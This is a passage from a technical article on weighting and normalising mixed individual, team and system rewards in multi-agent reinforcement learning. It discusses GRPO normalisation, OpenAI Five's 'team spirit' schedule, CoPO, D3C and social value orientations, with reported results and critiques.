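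One test of MATE used a StarCraft battle with three marines on each side. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary reward depended only on the damage the marines dealt, so it gave them no reason to protect themselves. Agents trained on the auxiliary reward alone, or on a plain or weighted sum of both rewards, won about half their battles. Agents trained on the true reward alone received it too rarely to learn a good policy.

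MATE won close to 100% of battles with both QMIX and a multi-agent form of PPO. IRAT did about as well with the multi-agent PPO. These results support keeping the policies separate but don't clearly justify adding a controller. With one auxiliary reward, MATE trains three policies per agent, while IRAT trains two. Each additional reward requires another policy.

### Normalising the components

An alternative that needs less computation is to keep a single policy but put the components on a common scale. How to do this has become an important choice in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method often used to train language models. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages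 that answer. With several reward components, a designer can add them before normalising or normalise each one before adding.

Suppose reward A is either 0 or 10, reward B is either 0 or 1, and both have the same weight. The last column averages the two normalised rewards.

| Answer | A | B | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 1 |
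| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −1 |

If the designer adds the rewards before normalising, A accounts for 99% of the variance in the total, so training strongly encourages answer 2 and discourages answer 3, although each succeeds on one of the two rewards. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both count equally.

Multiplying B by 10 before adding would solve the problem for this prompt. But if A varied only between 0 and 1 for the next prompt, the same factor would make B dominate. Normalising each component separately works for both prompts because it uses that component's spread in each group. Fixed weights can't reproduce this unless the ratio between the two spreads is the same for every prompt.

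*Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to an image generator trained with three rewards: text accuracy, correct text colour and overall picture quality. Adding the rewards first, with equal weights, greatly improved text and colour but raised the quality score only from 22.24 to 22.59. The full method raised the quality score to 23.31, with a slightly higher colour score than simple addition (0.952 against 0.947) and a slightly lower text score (0.938 against 0.943).

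The full method also changes how the model generates each group of images, but this change alone improved quality only modestly. The comparison used equal weights for the added rewards, so it doesn't show how well carefully tuned weights would have worked. The formulas, rather than this experiment, show that separate normalisation differs from retuning the weights.

The size of the updates also matters. Multi-GRPO divides the combined advantage by the number of rewards, three in this case. When Lyu and colleagues left out this division, all three scores rose further, with the text score going from 0.938 to 0.955. Some differences between methods may therefore come from the size of the updates rather than the balance between rewards.

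Normalising each reward separately has a drawback too. If a group's answers barely differ on one reward, dividing by the tiny spread makes those differences, which may be mostly noise, count as much as large differences on another reward.

Normalising credo's components would also change the agents' incentives. If raw rewards are independent and equally variable, the mean over 25 agents has a fifth of the spread of a single agent's reward. Normalising would therefore make the system component five times as large relative to the individual one, so ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ would act like about ⟨0.05, 0, 0.95⟩. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, this would give agents a reason to cooperate that they lack under the original weights. A designer who wants the weights to keep their stated meaning should mix the components first and then rescale the total.

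### Teams of language models

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, use mixed rewards to train small teams of language models, such as a coder that writes a program and a tester that writes tests for it. Their method, AT-GRPO, gives agent i the reward

rᵢ = α × team reward + local rewardᵢ.

They set α to 1 without tuning it. They cite Sheikh and Bölöni as an inspiration, although Sheikh and Bölöni's method, DE-MADDPG, was meant to avoid adding the two rewards this way.

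In the coding task, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code. The tester's local reward is the share of its tests that a correct reference program passes, which discourages faulty tests.

The weight α may matter little in this task. If the coder's two rewards use the same tests, its mixed reward is (1 + α) times the pass rate, and normalising removes this factor. AT-GRPO scores the tester's alternative responses before the coder can react to them, so the program, and therefore the team reward, would be the same for every response. Subtracting the group's mean would then remove the team reward, and the tester would learn only from its local reward.

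AT-GRPO's main innovation is how it forms groups. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but in a conversation between agents, each prompt includes the earlier messages, so two conversations rarely share a prompt after the first turn. AT-GRPO instead generates four responses each time an agent acts, compares them with one another, and continues the conversation from the one with the highest reward.

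The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, CodeContests contains programming problems, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

| Method | Sokoban | CodeContests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 9.0 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| Single model, GRPO | 14.0 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| Team, untrained | 16.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 |
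| Team, GRPO | 30.0 | 10.3 | 33.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, one shared model | 96.0 | 18.1 | 50.0 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, one model per role | 98.0 | 18.1 | 57.0 |

Training with ordinary GRPO made the team worse at programming and mathematics, while training with AT-GRPO improved it on all three tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute GRPO's poor results to comparisons between responses to different conversations. AT-GRPO's gain on CodeContests was only half a percentage point, so most of the team's advantage there came from working as a team rather than from training.

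In ablation experiments on a path-planning task, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to train together. A single untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 5% of the problems. Two agents that trained separately and then worked together solved 16%, while two that trained together solved 96%. When they swapped the jointly trained agents' policies, success fell to 6%, so each agent had learned a specialised role. These experiments don't vary α or remove either reward, so they can't separate the benefit of sharing a reward from the benefit of training together.

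Other work on language-model teams uses only the shared result. *DecArena* (2026) runs each task eight times, compares the overall rewards and, like *s³*, gives every decision in a run the same credit. This requires no local rewards or weights. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) instead applies the idea behind difference rewards, scoring each move against what the group would have achieved without it.

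## Setting the weights and letting them change

### Searching a grid

The simplest way to choose weights is to train agents with many different settings and keep the one that works best. Radke and colleagues tested 21 credos in Cleanup, varying the weights in increments of 0.2, which took 168 runs, or about 27 billion training steps in total. If each agent belonged to three teams instead of one, it would have five weights and 126 possible settings. With increments of 0.1, there would be 66 settings for one team and 1,001 for three.

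These counts assume that every agent has the same weights. If each of the three Cleanup teams could have its own credo, there would be 1,771 combinations, even ignoring which team has which. If every agent could have its own, there would be about 2 million. A grid search is therefore practical for a shared credo but not for unequal weights, which gave the best results in Durugkar and colleagues' tasks.

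Training one population on many reward balances takes less computation than training a separate population for each. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, tried this with simulated cars on a roundabout. In each episode, every car received a random balance between its own reward and that of nearby cars, and its policy took this balance as an input. After training, the researchers gave all cars the same balance and measured how many reached their destinations, then repeated the test with different balances to find where success peaked. But the cars had learned among neighbours with many different balances, so success might peak elsewhere for populations trained with a single balance.

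### Raising the team weight during training

A grid search keeps the weights constant during each run, but the best weights may depend on how much the agents have already learned. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that changed them on a schedule. OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the computer game Dota 2 in 2019. Each agent controlled one character, called a hero, and learned from

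rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρᵢ is the hero's raw reward, ρ̄ is the team's mean raw reward and τ is a number between 0 and 1 called "team spirit". In credo's notation, the weights are ⟨1 − τ, τ, 0⟩.

Team spirit affects only the rewards and penalties that go to a single hero, such as the rewards for collecting gold or gaining experience and the penalty for dying. All five heroes already receive the full reward for winning or for destroying an enemy building, so averaging it across the team makes no difference.

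OpenAI's researchers wanted the agents to maximise the whole team's success, which corresponds to τ = 1. They started τ at 0.3 because a lower value makes the updates less noisy early in training, when each agent still has to learn how to move and fight. At 0.3, an agent's own reward has an effective weight of 0.76 and each teammate's 0.06. In the original run, the researchers eventually raised τ to 1. In a second run, they kept it at 0.3 for 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it further to 1, but the agents matched the original system's skill before then.

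The researchers tested fixed values of τ in smaller experiments. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 105 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Agents reached ratings up to about 125 fastest with τ = 0, but reached 150 fastest with τ = 0.5. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but these experiments covered only the early part.

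The second run still had τ = 0.3 when its rating reached 210, so increasing τ earlier might have saved time. The evidence is indirect, because the smaller experiments used far less computing power. The researchers describe their schedule as far from optimised.

The timing of an increase in τ can also interact with other changes. Dota 2 has a powerful item called Divine Rapier, which a hero drops when it dies and any other hero can pick up. In the second run, the agents got worse after they began to use it. This had not happened in the original run, where the researchers added the item only after τ had reached 1. The researchers suspect that the item made rewards more variable and so harder to predict, but they did not test whether a higher τ would have prevented the problem.

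### Agents that adjust their own credo

With a schedule, a designer must decide when the weights change. Radke and Tilbury instead let each agent adjust its own credo. Each agent has a lower learner that uses PPO to learn how to behave in Cleanup, and an upper learner that uses Q-learning to choose the credo that determines the lower learner's reward.

The upper learner's state is the agent's current credo, one of the 21 on the grid. Every 96,000 steps (96 episodes), the upper learner either leaves the credo unchanged or moves 0.2 of the weight from one of the three components to another, which gives six possible moves. It chooses at random 20% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The lower learner doesn't receive the credo as input, so a change in credo affects it only through its rewards.

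The upper learner's reward is the mixed reward that its agent earns under the chosen credo. An agent can therefore increase this reward by behaving better or by choosing weights that give it a larger share of the same apples. The second option might lead agents to drift towards selfishness.

Suppose all six agents start with weights ⟨0, 0, 1⟩, three pick 500 apples each and the other three only clean. Every agent then receives a reward of 250. If one picker changes its weights to ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ and all agents behave as before, the ratio form of the mixed reward gives that picker 293 and every other agent 241. A cleaner that changed its weights in the same way would receive only 207. Pickers therefore have an immediate reason to become more selfish, while cleaners have a reason to keep sharing.

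If all three pickers make this move, each receives 278 and each cleaner receives 222. If the pickers become completely selfish, the cleaners receive nothing and have no reason to keep cleaning. The pickers would eventually suffer too as the river filled with waste, but each picker's loss would come later than its gain and would depend on what the other pickers did.

Sharing may also be hard to start in a selfish population. If everyone has ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ and one agent moves 0.2 of its weight to the system reward, it is the only contributor to the system pool and gets its whole contribution back. Its reward stays the same, so the upper learner receives no signal that sharing could help.

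Radke and Tilbury tested only the opposite starting point, with all agents at ⟨0, 0, 1⟩. Over four trials of 320 million steps, self-tuning agents reached a mean reward of about 320, more than the 264 for agents that kept full sharing but less than agents with fixed weights of ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ earned. These figures can't be compared with those in the earlier grid because a newer version of the training software made the agents learn more slowly.

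In the one trial that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, the agents first settled into three pickers and three cleaners. In the second half, one cleaner became a picker, giving the more efficient division of two cleaners and four pickers. The agents' credos also diverged. On one team, the cleaner put more weight on the system and the picker kept slightly more of its own reward, as expected from the calculation above. The agents don't appear to have collapsed into selfishness, but a longer run might have ended differently.

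The experiment does not show how much the upper learners learned. Each made only about 3,300 choices, and at 74% of the updates at least one of the six agents chose at random. Because the agents share pools, one agent's random choice also changes the others' rewards. Full sharing was already known to be a poor setting in Cleanup, so random changes might have produced some improvement too. A population with randomly changing credos would have been a useful comparison.

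The four self-tuning trials used less than 5% as many steps as the grid. But a designer who already knew that a high team weight worked well would have done better to keep it fixed.

### Tuning weights for the whole population

Designers can avoid selfish drift by choosing weights for their effect on the whole population. In an evolutionary search, for example, a designer trains several populations with different weights, copies the weights of the most successful populations with small random changes, and repeats. This requires no formula for how the weights affect behaviour, but it takes many training runs.

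Which weights spread depends on whether the search selects individual agents or whole groups. If it copies the weights of the agents that earn the most, a selfish picker in a group of generous cleaners will pass on its selfish weights. Sharing can spread if the search instead copies the weights of the groups that earn the most. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee et al.) suggests using evolutionary methods to find the best mixture of preferences for each environment, but does not test this.

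Peng and colleagues' method, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), adjusts the weights during a single run. Each car learns from

cos(φ) × its own reward + sin(φ) × its neighbourhood's mean reward,

where the neighbourhood contains all cars within a fixed distance. It works like a team whose members change as the cars move. At φ = 0°, a car learns only from its own reward. At 45° the two components have equal weight, and at 90° only the neighbourhood counts. A negative angle would reward a car for its neighbours' losses.

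Each car draws its φ from a normal distribution, and the training algorithm adjusts the distribution's mean and spread to raise the average reward of all the cars on the road. After each update, it calculates how a slightly different φ would have changed the policy and whether that change would have raised the average reward. If φ is 0°, for instance, a small increase gives the neighbourhood's reward some influence on the policy. The algorithm raises φ if the policy changes that improve the neighbourhood's reward also improve the average reward, and lowers φ if they reduce the average.

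Peng and colleagues tested CoPO in five traffic scenes that started with 10 to 40 cars, using eight random seeds for each. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

| Training reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Neighbourhood only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
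| All cars' average only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ from a fixed distribution around zero | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
| CoPO | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

CoPO did best in every scene. Its lead was largest at the intersection, where cars trained on their own reward rushed into the middle and blocked one another. CoPO's cars learned to yield and queue. On the roundabout, CoPO's lead over cars trained on their own reward was about three percentage points, which is less than the variation between CoPO's runs.

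Training the cars on the average reward of all cars failed completely, even though that average was useful for choosing the weights. Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of connecting one car's actions with everyone's average. This should be less of a problem in the parking lot, which had only ten cars, but no car succeeded there either, so something else may have contributed.

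The table does not show that CoPO found better weights than a grid search would have. The fixed distribution was narrow and centred on zero, so those cars were nearly selfish. A fairer test would have fixed φ at a value already found to work well. Cars with this distribution also did much worse at the tollgate than completely selfish cars, 60.5% against 82.9%, which is odd because their incentives should have been very similar.

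The more recent α-fair method of Xu and colleagues (2026) also changes the weights during training, but it uses a fixed formula, whereas CoPO learns which balance raises the average reward.

### Learning what to give away

CoPO needs a central process that has access to all the cars' rewards and adjusts one distribution for all of them. D3C's agents instead set their own shares. Each starts by keeping 99% of its reward and dividing the remaining 1% equally among the others.

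Gemp and colleagues derived D3C's learning rule from the price of anarchy. This is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so they use an upper bound that holds only near the agents' current policies. They split the bound into one part per agent. An agent's part grows when its mixed reward is getting worse, which gives the agent a signal it can measure by itself.

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a small random change to its shares and keeps it for a random number of training steps. If its mixed return falls in that time, it adjusts its original shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it normally returns to the original shares. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player changes its action only after a bad result. Agents need to exchange only their rewards, not their policies or observations.

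Like the upper learner in self-tuned credo, this rule relies on the agent's own mixed reward, but D3C agents mainly react to losses. An agent whose return is steady or rising has little reason to change its shares, even if it could earn more by sharing less. This may slow a drift towards selfishness, though the drift could still happen.

In one test, four drivers travel on a small road network. Without a shortcut, they split evenly between two routes and each trip takes 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens, each driver gains by using it whatever the others do, but if all four use it, each trip takes 80 minutes. Selfish learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C drivers came close to the best possible average. The drivers in this test could calculate exactly how their shares affected the outcome, so they did not need random trials.

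Gemp and colleagues used the trial method in a game called Coins, where two agents collect coins and each agent has its own type. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but taking the other agent's type costs that agent 2. D3C agents approached the total return of fully cooperative agents, but their behaviour was not always stable. In one run, both agents learned to cooperate, then briefly kept more of their own rewards and took each other's coins before cooperating again. Similar swings occurred with various settings of the algorithm.

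In a five-agent version of Cleanup, D3C raised both the total reward and individual agents' rewards compared with training without sharing. Full sharing always led to two agents that only cleaned and three that picked apples. D3C agents took turns cleaning and picking, and all of them earned something. Gemp and colleagues assume that full sharing gives the highest possible total reward, but this did not hold in Radke and colleagues' six-agent experiments.

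### Populations with different preferences

Agents that tune their own weights usually end up with different ones. McKee and colleagues studied such differences directly by giving each agent a fixed social value orientation, a measure of how it prefers rewards to be divided between itself and others. They first define a reward angle,

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward).

If the agent and the others earn 4 each, θ is 45°. If the others earn 8 on average and the agent still earns 4, it is about 63°. The agent then learns from

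Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|,

where rᵢ is its raw reward and w sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° favours outcomes in which only the agent earns anything, 45° favours equal rewards and 90° favours outcomes in which only the others earn.

Unlike a weighted sum of rewards, the angle depends only on how rewards are divided, so 4 each and 400 each are equally close to a target of 45°. An agent with this target also receives a penalty when the others earn more than it does. As with inequity aversion, the agent could reduce this penalty by lowering their rewards, even if nobody gained. CoPO uses a similar angle but turns it into weights on the rewards, so at any angle between 0° and 90° a car never gains from its neighbours' losses alone.

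McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of the apple-harvesting dilemma with separate patches of apples. Each episode used five agents drawn at random from the population. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations with mean targets from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. An equality of 1 means that all agents earn the same.

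| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
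| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the best uniform populations and shared it far more equally. In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists had the highest total reward, but a few agents collected most of it. McKee and colleagues explain that when every agent prefers the others to earn, most specialise in helping and a few specialise in taking the rewards.

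Specialists are less useful when the group changes every episode. If 6 of the 30 agents were pickers and the rest only cleaned, about 30% of groups of five would contain no picker. The six agents in Radke and colleagues' experiments always played together, so fixed roles did not carry this risk.

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn more general policies. They base this mainly on the median return. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones, and in Cleanup it was 14.4 and 4.2. A high median shows that rewards were not confined to a few specialists, but it only indirectly measures how well an agent would do with unfamiliar partners.

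It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from diversity. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from uniform altruists in both average preference and spread. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, uniform and mixed populations both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, the median return in Cleanup rose with the mean target, but McKee and colleagues found no significant sign that a wider spread strengthened this effect. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread seemed to help populations with a high mean. The Cleanup result may therefore partly reflect the benefit Radke and colleagues found in keeping a little self-interest.

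Preferences did affect how agents divided the work. In one successful mixed population in Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and were more likely to leave for the river while there were still apples to pick. In a HarvestPatch population, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch unpicked and kept further away from other agents, which protected the patches from overuse.

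### Random weights as training

Weights can also be used only during training. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) gives agents new weights at the start of every training episode, then tests them with purely individual rewards.

For each episode, the method divides the agents into random groups, draws a random weight for every pair within a group and scales each agent's weights so that they add up to 1. Agents in different groups do not share rewards. Each agent sees only a noisy version of the weights and knows how noisy it is, and the amount of noise varies between agents. An agent may therefore not know whether another agent benefits from its success, and Baker expected it to learn to judge others by their actions.

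OpenAI Five's researchers had also tried random weights, drawing τ for each game from a list of four values, hoping to encourage more varied play. The agents could see the value. The researchers stopped after a short time because the randomization did not seem to help.

Baker's simplest test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and agents could see both players' last actions. Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to defect. Agents trained with random weights cooperated with copies of themselves, even though their rewards in the test were purely individual. They also learned to reciprocate, defecting more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

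Agents started to reciprocate sooner when their information about the weights was noisier. Reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards almost equally and knew all the weights. In further tests, Baker found that reciprocity also depended on each agent having different information and practising against earlier versions of itself.

Baker used three agents to test whether an agent would respond to behavior it had only observed. One agent watched the others play and then met one of them for the first time. It defected much more often against a player that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated. Agents were less reliable at tracking reputations over a longer series of games. In some runs, they cooperated up to 60% more with a partner that had treated them well than with a constant defector, but they still made many mistakes.

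Baker also reports that agents trained in this way formed teams, although no rule assigned them to teams and each could gain in the short term by betraying a partner. In Radke and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, agents never saw what their partners had done, so random weights could not have taught them to reciprocate.
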